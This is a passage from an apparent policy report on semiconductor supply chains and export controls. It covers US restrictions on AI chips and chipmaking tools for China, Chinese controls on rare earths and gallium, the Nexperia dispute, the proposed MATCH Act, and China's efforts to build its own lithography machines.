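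The lighter metals are therefore a weaker chokepoint. Henry Sanderson of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told S&P Global (2026) that he did not believe neodymium, the main rare earth in magnets, was in short supply outside China.

Governments began to spend more after the controls of April 2025. That July the US Department of Defense agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Without such a guarantee, China could put new competitors out of business by relaxing its controls and letting prices fall. In October 2025 the American, Australian and Japanese governments backed a plan to extract gallium at an Alcoa alumina refinery in Western Australia. The plant would supply about a tenth of world demand. It could start much sooner than a new mine because the refinery already processes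 the bauxite.

Private companies have little reason to build a second source of gallium or EUV photoresist, because the markets are small and the established supplier can cut its price. But the small markets also mean that a government can fund a substitute at modest cost if the technology is available. Government funding is more promising for gallium, where one plant can make a noticeable difference to supply, than for EUV photoresist, where each customer would still need months to test the substitute.

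### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips that car makers use in huge numbers. It made most of its wafers in Europe, but about 70% of its shipments came from a packaging plant in Dongguan, China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took powers over the company's decisions, and a Dutch court suspended its chief executive. China blocked exports from Dongguan, and Nexperia's Dutch managers stopped sending wafers there. Car makers soon faced shortages. Within weeks, China allowed exports for civilian use and the Dutch government suspended its order.

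The company remained divided. Its Chinese business found other wafers and restarted the Dongguan plant. In November 2026 the Dutch company sought $2 billion from Wingtech for building a separate supply chain, a claim that Wingtech rejects, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). The court-appointed officials who oversee the company plan to find out whether investors would buy a stake in it, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Both governments compromised quickly because each side depended on the other, but the two halves of the company still tried to manage without each other.

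### When each side can deny the other something

FDD (2025), an American think tank, argues that to keep its options open, China delayed its October rules rather than cancelling them. The United States did much the same with its rule on subsidiaries. Each government can now threaten to restore a restriction without facing the consequences of applying it. But the threat alone can weaken a chokepoint, because customers respond to it. South Korean companies stockpiled materials that Japan never restricted, and a two-month extension gives a magnet buyer little reason to stop looking for a second supplier.

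A cutoff of materials also takes effect faster than a ban on new chipmaking machines. Chip factories use up chemicals and car factories use up magnets, so production can stop once stocks run out, perhaps within months. Machines already in place keep running after a ban, although they still need parts and service. But the materials can be replaced sooner than the machines. Several companies outside China already know how to refine gallium and rare earths, and governments can pay them to expand. ASML needed decades to develop its EUV machines, and spending has not yet produced a second commercial supplier. China may therefore have the stronger threat over the next few years, while the threat from the United States and its allies may last longer.

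## United States controls on chips and chipmaking tools for China

The United States restricts China's access to both AI chips and the machines China could use to make its own. A ban on chips reduces the computing power available to Chinese companies fairly quickly. A ban on machines takes years to limit what Chinese factories can produce, and it requires cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan. Since 2018, the US government has mostly tightened its policy on machines, while its policy on chips has changed direction several times.

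### How the rules work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Department of Commerce, writes and enforces the rules. Most require exporters to apply for a licence rather than banning sales outright, and BIS announces in advance how it will judge applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses nearly all of them, while under case-by-case review it may approve them. BIS can therefore reopen a trade without removing the licence requirement, as it did for Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026.

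The Entity List names foreign companies and institutes. A supplier needs a licence to send them almost any American product, including ones that other buyers can get freely. BIS added Huawei in May 2019 and SMIC, China's largest foundry, in December 2020. Because the list works by name, a listed company can try to order through a subsidiary or a new firm. The subsidiary rule would have covered every company at least half owned by a listed one, but Washington suspended it in the truce over rare earths.

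For AI chips, BIS sets limits on performance. Its main measure is:

total processing performance = peak operations per second, in trillions × bits per operation

A chip can usually do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time, so multiplying the number of operations per second by the number of bits puts both on the same scale. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800 (989 × 16).

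The October 2022 rules required a licence for chips that scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and later the H800, which kept the arithmetic performance of the A100 and H100 but had connections slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on connection speed and added a limit on performance density, which is the score divided by the die area in square millimetres. The density limit was meant to stop buyers from getting around the rules by combining many small, efficient chips.

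Nvidia designed its next product for China, the H20, around these numbers. BIS wanted to review sales of any chip with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 scores 2,368. It uses the H100's 814 mm² die with much of the circuitry switched off, so its density is 2,368 / 814, or 2.9. It therefore fell just below the 2,400 score limit and the 3.2 density limit. But it reads its memory at 4,000 gigabytes a second, faster than the H100's 3,350. Memory is often the bottleneck when a large model answers users, so the H20 was much more useful than its score suggests.

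BIS controls some chipmaking machines by type and others by destination. Since October 2022 an exporter has needed a licence for any American item, however simple, that will help a Chinese factory make advanced chips. For logic chips, "advanced" means roughly 14 or 16 nm and below. The same etching machine can therefore need a licence for a 7 nm factory but not for a 28 nm one. The 2022 rules also require American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before supporting an advanced Chinese factory, even if they use no American goods. Within days of the announcement, toolmakers were pulling American staff out of such factories.

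Two further rules cover goods made abroad. A foreign product sold to China normally falls under American rules if more than 25% of its value is American content. The foreign direct product rule can also cover products made with American technology, software or machines. BIS can therefore claim authority over a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan, even if it contains no American parts, because TSMC uses machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. In 2020 BIS applied the rule to chips for Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying the company that September. Every leading foundry needs American machines, so none could sensibly refuse to comply. Suppliers of simpler goods have taken more risks. In 2023 the American company Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for supplying Huawei with hard drives covered by the rule.

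### From EUV to HBM

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | The Netherlands, under American pressure, lets ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to SMIC lapse |
| May 2019 to August 2020 | The United States puts Huawei on the Entity List, then extends the foreign direct product rule to its chips |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts AI chips, tools for advanced factories and the services of US persons |
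| July 2023 | Japan requires licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands requires licences for newer immersion DUV machines |
| October 2023 | The United States tightens its chip limits and claims authority over some older immersion machines |
| December 2024 | The United States restricts HBM and more tools, and adds 140 names to the Entity List |
| April to August 2025 | The United States stops sales of the H20, then allows them again |
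| January 2026 | The United States begins case-by-case review of H200 sales |

The US rules of October 2022 put American toolmakers at a disadvantage, because Tokyo Electron, Nikon and ASML could still sell China machines that Applied Materials or Lam could not. The US government spent the following months persuading Japan and the Netherlands to adopt controls of their own. The Dutch rules covered immersion lithography machines that align one chip layer with another to within 1.5 nm. They left out a slightly less accurate ASML model, the NXT:1980i, although chipmakers can use it to make 7 nm chips by multipatterning.

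BIS then also claimed authority over shipments of that model to advanced Chinese factories, even if the machine contained only a trace of American content. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing. When BIS extended its foreign direct product rule to more tools that December, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands. Washington had moved first each time, though both sides could present this as cooperation between equals.

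The HBM rule of December 2024 restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. Huawei could design an AI chip and have SMIC make the logic dies, but it still needed HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. All three use American tools, so the foreign direct product rule could cover the South Korean companies as well. Chinese companies had time to stockpile HBM before the rule took effect, which affects how many chips Huawei can make.

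### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and materials it could no longer use. In May BIS stopped sales of chip-design software to China for about five weeks. The US government then reversed both decisions, and American officials linked the reversals to Chinese exports of rare earths. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the H20 in China.

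By then Chinese officials were urging companies not to buy the H20, and the country's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

That December President Trump allowed sales of a much stronger chip, the H200, which has the arithmetic performance of the H100 and more memory. The BIS rule of January 2026 opened case-by-case review to chips with a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits, while Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, scores about 36,000. The Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).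 The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, but testing the chips in the United States lets Washington collect a 25% tariff when they arrive from Taiwan.

AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) gives licensing figures released in November by a House of Representatives committee for the H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. The table lists them alongside reports of where the H200s went.

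| Stage | Chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Companies asked to ship | Over 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| BIS approved | 879,000 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Early November 2026 |
| Reached large internet companies | About 10,000 each | August to November 2026 |

The approvals for Nvidia's H200 included 272,000 chips, or 31%, for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military. Few of the approved chips had arrived by the summer. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that in July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, called the quantity "trivial". ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips in August, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), and a few other companies followed. If five companies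 each received about 10,000, deliveries came to about 6% of the number approved.

Nvidia's accounts suggest a somewhat larger trade. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter ending 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips. But 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion at that price, far more than Nvidia has reported. The Hong Kong figure comes from two unnamed people, so it is weaker evidence than Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia has since stopped shipping licensed chips to China and has not explained why.

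The main obstacle to deliveries in 2026 was the Chinese government. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes the stockpile to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology. China's technology companies wanted the chips, so officials compromised by approving imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each buyer's allowance may be as high as 100,000 chips, but most of them have to stay outside the mainland. Chinese companies can still use those chips in data centres abroad.

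Beijing had good reason to be wary of importing American chips. Washington had cut off sales of the H20 and restored them within four months, and the US commerce secretary had said publicly that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in milder terms that selling older chips would keep China dependent on American infrastructure. Every imported H200 also takes an order away from a Chinese chipmaker that needs production experience. By holding back imports, Beijing accepts less computing power now in exchange for a larger home market for Huawei and others.

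### Where the controls leaked

Chinese factories bought many machines before the rules could stop them. The Netherlands announced its controls in March 2023, but they took effect only in September, and ASML could use some existing licences until the end of the year. In December 2023 China imported about $1.1 billion of Dutch lithography machines, roughly ten times as much as a year earlier. A US House committee later counted $38 billion of Chinese purchases from the five largest toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022 and 39% of those companies' sales. Most of these purchases were legal. The machines will run for many years. In 2023 SMIC was already using immersion DUV lithography to make a 7 nm processor for a Huawei phone.

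Rules based on destination are also hard to enforce, because a factory can change what it makes after the machines arrive. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that a bridge for carrying wafers connected two SMIC buildings in Shanghai, only one of which was under the strictest controls. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for illegally shipping ion implanters, which shoot charged atoms into wafers, to SMIC through South Korea.

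Chinese toolmakers can still buy many of the foreign subsystems used in machines covered by export bans, such as pumps, valves and power supplies. BIS restricts American parts for some Chinese tools, but many parts have ordinary industrial uses and come from several countries.

The largest known leak of AI chips came through TSMC. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC die inside a Huawei AI processor, four years after TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei. Other Chinese companies had ordered the dies. American officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million of them. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, so these were enough for a million chips. A source told CSIS that a quarter fail in packaging, which would leave about 750,000. Each chip has a little under 80% of an H100's peak rate,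 so together they would match the peak rate of about 600,000 H100s.

In January 2025, after Huawei already had the dies, BIS responded by shifting the burden of proof to foundries. A foundry must now assume that a large logic chip made at 16 nm or below is a restricted AI chip unless an approved designer or packaging company confirms that it is not.

Smuggling of finished chips is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Smugglers usually buy servers through a company in a country such as Malaysia or Singapore and send them on under false papers. In December 2025, the US Department of Justice announced a case in which a network had relabelled Nvidia chips with an invented brand name and exported or tried to export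 at least $160 million worth.

Chinese companies can also rent remote access to restricted chips in data centres outside China, which is generally legal. In April 2026 the chairmen of two House committees named smuggling and remote access as weaknesses in the controls (House Intelligence Committee, 2026).

### What the controls cost and what they denied

In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. In the days around the announcement, these suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% relative to what the wider market would predict. The suppliers lost an average of $857 million in market value, and $130 billion in total, which implies there were about 150 of them.

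The suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including those the controls didn't cover. Crosignani and colleagues found no sign that the suppliers replaced them with customers in the United States or in friendly countries. The suppliers' profitability and employment also fell, as did bank lending to them. One explanation is that suppliers expected further controls and stopped trading early, as some South Korean buyers of Japanese materials did.

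The $130 billion reflects investors' estimate, made within a few days, of all the future profit the companies would lose, rather than an annual loss, and it covers many industries besides chips. For toolmakers, that estimate would have been too pessimistic, at least at first, because their sales to China rose steeply in 2023 and 2024. Those sales reduced what the controls cost the companies, but they also meant that a lot of equipment still reached China. Nvidia's losses are easier to trace. The company said that the H20 decision prevented $2.5 billion of sales in the quarter that ended in April 2025 and about $8 billion in the next.

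Licensing data suggest that the United States withheld roughly 2.5 million chips, since companies asked to ship 3.4 million and BIS approved 879,000. Counting each H200 as one H100-equivalent allows the computing power withheld to be compared with the other flows.

| Flow | H100-equivalents, roughly |
|---|---|
| Requested but not approved, December 2025 to May 2026 | 2.5 million |
| Approved in the same period | 0.9 million |
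| TSMC dies that reached Huawei | 0.6 million |
| Smuggled in 2024, middle estimate | 0.1 million |

Epoch AI counted about 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025. If China had a tenth of them, or 1.5 million, another 2.5 million would have multiplied its total by 2.7. That is about a year of growth at a rate of 2.5-fold a year.

This is an upper estimate. Some applications may have been speculative or still pending, and several may have covered the same demand. Beijing would probably have blocked many of the chips, as it did with those that BIS approved. The calculation leaves out Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies might have wanted more but had no hope of getting approved.

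### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would put more pressure on allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking tools. The original version gave countries such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced tools in China, according to *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act over ASML chip tool* (Stanciuc, 2026). If they did not, the Department of Commerce would have to apply American controls to their companies' machines. BIS has threatened to do this since 2023, but the bill would take away its discretion over whether to act.

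The main new target is immersion DUV lithography. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, but it can still sell some immersion machines there and service those already delivered. A ban on servicing could do more damage than a ban on sales. If a factory had 50 immersion machines running 90% of the time and added five a year, a sales ban would end its growth of 10% a year. If a servicing ban led to poor maintenance that cut running time to 60%, the factory would lose a third of its present output. The speed of that decline would depend on the factory's stock of spare parts and on how much its own engineers could repair.

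The Dutch government rejected the proposed US MATCH Act in November. It objected on grounds of both national sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesperson called measures that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners". The trade minister, Sjoerdsma, planned talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December. The European Union's trade commissioner has said allies should agree on such restrictions together.

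ASML could lose up to $9 billion of sales under the MATCH Act, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argues that a ban would only make Chinese toolmakers develop their own machines faster. American toolmakers have an interest in a ban because they already face stricter rules than their foreign competitors.

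In July congressional leaders moved to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Support for the chip measures grew in November after reports linked Huang to a businesswoman whom US officials accuse of ties to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation. Huang, who has resigned from Nvidia, told Congress that he had shared no sensitive information.

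On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the three bills to the defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). But on the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the MATCH Act too broad and expected it might have to wait. The text of the defence bill, released later that day, included the act.

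Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld (*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026) that the new version is softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in several critical tools that companies may now export to China. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) cites a report that the text also still pressures allies to stop servicing machines in Chinese factories.

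The other two measures concern chips. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their chips to prevent smuggling. This requirement may deepen Chinese suspicions that American chips contain tracking devices. The defence bill would also make the Department of Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips.

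None of this was law on 9 December 2026, when the bill was due before the House Rules Committee. It still needed final votes in both chambers and the president's signature. China had denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

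## China's effort to make its own chipmaking machines

Foreign export controls limit Chinese chipmakers to the machines they already own, those they can still buy abroad and those that Chinese companies can make. The Chinese government was paying for domestic machines long before the controls. By 2025, Chinese toolmakers supplied about a third of the equipment that the country's chip factories bought. But their most advanced lithography machine is still being tested and resembles one that ASML introduced in 2008.

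### The Big Fund and the 50% rule

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, began in September 2014. It buys stakes in chip companies with money from the finance ministry, state-owned companies and banks. It raised about 139 billion yuan in its first phase, 204 billion in October 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in May 2024, roughly as much as the first two phases combined. The fund first concentrated on chip factories, but Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that it is now directing money towards lithography and design software.

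Local governments have also spent heavily, and total public spending is uncertain. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites an estimate of $150 billion so far. The Cipher Brief attributes a similar figure to the American chip industry's trade association, but that figure covers 2014 to 2030, so some of the money may not have been spent yet.

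Some of the money was wasted. Wuhan Hongxin, a start-up with local government backing, announced a 128-billion-yuan factory for advanced chips, ran out of cash in 2020 and closed without selling any chips. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators opened cases against the head of the Big Fund and several managers of its money. In 2025 a court gave a suspended death sentence for corruption to the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group the fund had backed. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) attributes slow spending in the latest phase to officials' caution after such scandals.

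The results were mixed even for efforts that involved no theft. The government wanted domestic companies to supply 70% of China's chips by 2025, but they supplied about 30%. In March 2026 several industry leaders, including a co-founder of SMIC, described the country's toolmakers as "small, fragmented, and weak" and called for mergers.

Money also could not make chipmakers buy Chinese tools. A former employee of Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, told Reuters that SMIC used to prefer American equipment and hardly gave domestic suppliers a chance. According to Daily Sabah's *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025), the government now requires companies seeking approval for new capacity to show that at least half of their equipment will be Chinese, though it has not published the rule. Officials usually reject applications that fall short, but are more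 flexible about advanced production lines, for which China does not yet make enough suitable machines.

### Huawei as coordinator

A new lithography machine needs a lens, a laser and moving tables from different suppliers, and a factory willing to risk its wafers on the machine. Huawei is bringing these companies together. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, Huawei invests in the suppliers and helps get their machines into factories, including SMIC's. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, described Huawei's role in immersion lithography to the Financial Times as "project management".

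Paul Triolo writes in American Affairs that Huawei's network includes about 2,000 companies, with some 30 organisations working on advanced lithography. He opposes many of the American controls and relies largely on unnamed people in the industry. He says Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang and the state planning agency support Huawei, while a rival camp, made up of the industry ministry and the Big Fund, supports a broader group of companies and worries about Huawei's influence. Huawei has recruited engineers from other chip companies, and the central authorities have pressed SMIC to devote most of its advanced capacity to Huawei's chips. Huawei is also building its own factories in Shenzhen and Dongguan, which could eventually compete with SMIC.

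Rivalry and secrecy make progress hard to judge. Before a trade fair in October 2025, a Shenzhen official hinted in a video that SiCarrier, a local toolmaker, would announce a surprise. Many people expected news about EUV, but SiCarrier presented software for designing circuit boards. The Financial Times reports that the company has close technical ties to Huawei, which denies any affiliation.

Some of the boldest targets also have weak sources. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, supposedly told President Xi Jinping at a February 2025 meeting that China would be 70% self-sufficient in chips by 2028. American Affairs traces the figure to an unofficial summary that circulated online and notes that state media left it out of their accounts.

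### Strong in etching, weak in lithography

The table shows the Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market in 2025.

| Type of tool | Domestic share | Some Chinese makers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and photoresist removal | About 50% | Naura, ACM Research | Daily Sabah |
| Etching | Over 40% | AMEC, Naura | Tom's Hardware |
| Thin-film deposition | Over 40% | Naura, Piotech | Tom's Hardware |
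| Inspection and measurement | 25% | Skyverse | Tom's Hardware |
| Lithography | 18% | SMEE | Tom's Hardware |
| All tools | 35% | | Tom's Hardware |

Most of these figures come from China's own chip industry association, but a rough check supports them. CSIS puts Chinese toolmakers' overall share at 25% in 2024. That year China spent $49.5 billion on equipment for wafer factories, $38 billion of it with the five largest foreign toolmakers. The remaining 23% includes sales by smaller foreign companies, so the official share may be slightly too high.

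Naura's revenue was 27.1 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 6.1 billion in all of 2020. That is an annual rate of about $5 billion, roughly a seventh of ASML's total sales, including service. SMIC uses Naura's etching machines on its 14 nm line and is testing them at 7 nm. Naura has also learned to make wafer holders for machines from the American company Lam Research, which can no longer service some of its equipment in China.

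Chinese companies have made more progress in etching than in lithography partly because a factory can try an etching machine at little risk. It can use the new machine for one step, compare the wafers with those from a foreign machine and switch back if the new machine's wafers are worse. A large factory also needs many etching chambers. AMEC had more than 5,000 in use at the end of 2024, which gave its engineers extensive production experience. A chipmaker needs far fewer lithography machines, and an error in one can affect every later step.

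The 18% share in lithography is weak evidence about advanced chips, because most of it consists of machines for old processes and for packaging. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), long the main Chinese lithography company, sells nothing more advanced than a dry DUV machine for 90 nm chips. State-affiliated buyers placed a record 421 orders for domestic lithography equipment in 2025, but these were worth only 850 million yuan in total. The orders averaged 2 million yuan, or less than $300,000, which suggests that most were for parts.

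### How SMIC prints fine lines without EUV

SMIC makes its most advanced chips with foreign immersion DUV machines. In 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro phone processor, which SMIC makes on a process called N+3. The finest wires are 32.5 nm apart, measured from one line to the next. That is too close together for double patterning, so SMIC uses quadruple patterning, as Intel did at 10 nm. Notebookcheck and KOCPC describe the basic method. For wires 32.5 nm apart, it works roughly as follows:

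1. The lithography machine prints temporary lines 130 nm apart.
2. A deposition machine covers them with a thin, even film.
3. An etching machine removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it standing on both sides of each line, as a pair of narrow walls.
4. Another etching step removes the original lines. The walls that remain are 65 nm apart.
5. The factory repeats the deposition and etching with the walls as the new lines, which brings the spacing to 32.5 nm.
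6. Further exposures cut the long parallel lines into separate wires.

An EUV machine could print lines at this spacing in a single exposure, because its limit is about 26 nm. Quadruple patterning needs extra masks for the cuts and keeps wafers in the factory longer. Deposition and etching machines do much of the additional work, so the lack of EUV increases demand for the tools that Chinese companies make best.

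Accurate alignment also becomes harder. If the lines and the gaps between them are each about 16 nm wide, a cut must sever one line without touching its neighbours. The edge of the cut can be off by about 8 nm at most, and uneven lines or walls use up some of that allowance. The ASML machines under the Dutch controls align layers to within 1.5 nm, which leaves some room for the other errors. In December 2025, SMEE won a government contract for an older type of machine with an alignment error of 15 nm, too large for such cuts. Wccftech's *Huawei's Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* explains that these placement errors become more serious as a chipmaker adds patterning steps.

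Extra patterning cycles also lower yield. If a process needs 30 more cycles than an EUV process would, and each extra cycle ruins 1% of the dies, about 74% survive, before any other losses.

SMIC's N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography for several layers. The Tom's Hardware article *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* attributes the density to tighter wiring and to layout changes, such as placing electrical contacts directly above the transistors. The transistors have changed little from SMIC's previous process. SemiAnalysis concludes that N+3 does not match N6 in cost or maturity, and Huawei's chip performs about as well as leading phone processors did three years earlier.

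TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* finds SMIC's N+3 process considerably less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, although some reports class it as 5 nm. TSMC had passed N+3's density by 2020, and SMIC reached it in late 2025. SMIC's earlier 7 nm chip for Huawei, in 2023, also came five years after TSMC's. Measured by when each company reached the same milestone, SMIC therefore stayed about five years behind TSMC over those two generations. SemiAnalysis thinks that SMIC's next process could approach the density of TSMC's 5 nm and that a later one could reach that of Intel's 18A, though neither would necessarily match those processes in speed or energy use.

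SMIC's yield on large AI dies is uncertain. An American Affairs article gives two very different figures for Huawei's Ascend chips. One estimate assumes 30 good dies per wafer, but elsewhere the article cites reports of fewer than ten out of about sixty. For a 665 mm² die, the size in one Ascend generation, the simple yield formula gives about 0.1 defects per square centimetre for the first figure and almost 0.3 or more for the second. Even the higher defect density would allow a good yield of phone chips.

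### A domestic immersion machine

SMIC depends on ASML machines to make its advanced chips, and foreign governments could stop ASML from servicing those machines, as the MATCH Act aims to do. A Chinese immersion machine would reduce that risk. SMEE planned to finish one for 28 nm chips in late 2022, but the first Chinese machine of this kind didn't reach SMIC until the summer of 2025. It came from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of SiCarrier.

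In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun to make DUV chipmaking machines. Reuters identified the company as Aishengna, according to The Kathmandu Post's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. Two state-owned investors founded it in 2023 with 7 billion yuan, and it has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. It plans to build about five machines in 2026 for the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong, and about 20 in 2027.

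ASML typically delivers roughly 130 immersion machines a year, so even the Chinese plan for 2027 equals only 15% of that number. The Chinese machine reportedly prints features for 28 nm chips in one exposure and could reach 7 nm with multipatterning. The Financial Times compared an earlier version with ASML's NXT:1950i from 2008. If factories start using the Chinese design in 2027, as SMIC hoped, it will be 19 years behind by the milestone measure.

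The machine could still be useful despite resembling an old model, because ASML's machines of that period could already print fine patterns. Chipmakers care more about how quickly it exposes wafers, how accurately it aligns them and how often it breaks down, but nobody has published those figures. Analysts at JP Morgan therefore distinguish between building a handful of machines and building ones that a factory can rely on for thousands of wafers. The deliveries in 2026 are mainly for testing whether the machines are that reliable.

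The machine also still depends on foreign parts, including many important components from Japan, and delays at Chinese suppliers limited production in 2026. According to Stanciuc, the Financial Times found that Yuliangsheng's machine uses projection lenses from Zeiss, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If both are true, the lenses may have come from used ASML machines. That might supply a few prototypes, but making 20 machines a year would require 20 sets of lenses, each taken from a machine that could otherwise have kept making chips.

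### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine (summarised in Jacobs, *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*). Engineers completed the prototype in early 2025, and it fills almost an entire factory floor. At the time of the report, it could produce EUV light but had made no chips. The government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

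The team includes former ASML engineers, some of whom work under false names. Recruits from abroad have received signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan. About 100 young engineers take apart components from foreign lithography machines and rebuild them while cameras record each step, so that others can repeat the work. Some parts came from second-hand ASML, Nikon and Canon machines. According to American Affairs, these probably included few EUV parts, because no spare EUV machines were available to dismantle. Engineers can adapt wafer-handling equipment and some other mechanical parts from DUV machines, but not the lenses.

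In October 2026, Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, publicly confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). His statement does not show how well the machine works. American Affairs found no independent proof even of the light source, although some of its contacts believe a prototype has existed since about 2024.

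Langdao Silex, a two-year-old Shanghai company, displayed an EUV light source the same month. The company claims that 90% of the components are Chinese and that mass production is three to five years away. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) reports that a Langdao source is listed as producing more than 15 watts of EUV light from a 1,000-watt laser and running continuously for over 100 hours. ASML's suppliers passed 10 watts in 2013 and needed about five more years to reach the 250 watts that made volume production practical. Langdao would have to match that pace to meet its schedule.

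The comparison could overstate Langdao's relative output. Makers of commercial sources usually count only the light that enters the rest of the machine, after losses at the first mirror, and Langdao does not specify where it measured its 15 watts. If it keeps the same ratio of laser power to EUV light, it will need a laser of about 17,000 watts to reach 250 watts, and the stronger laser will produce more heat and tin debris. In *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, Li (2026) identifies power and long-term stability as the main engineering problems.

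Other Chinese groups are further along on some measures. A team at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with a different method, heating the plasma with an electric discharge. Another group, led by Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology, converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light. A commercial source needs 5.5%.

*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts in South Korea, whose chipmakers use EUV machines, doubt that China can develop a viable one within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thinks China's announcements of progress may be intended to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-funded projects have to show results, and that publicity helps them attract more money. These motives are reasons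 to discount the claims, but they would exist however fast the technology was advancing.

### From light to volume production

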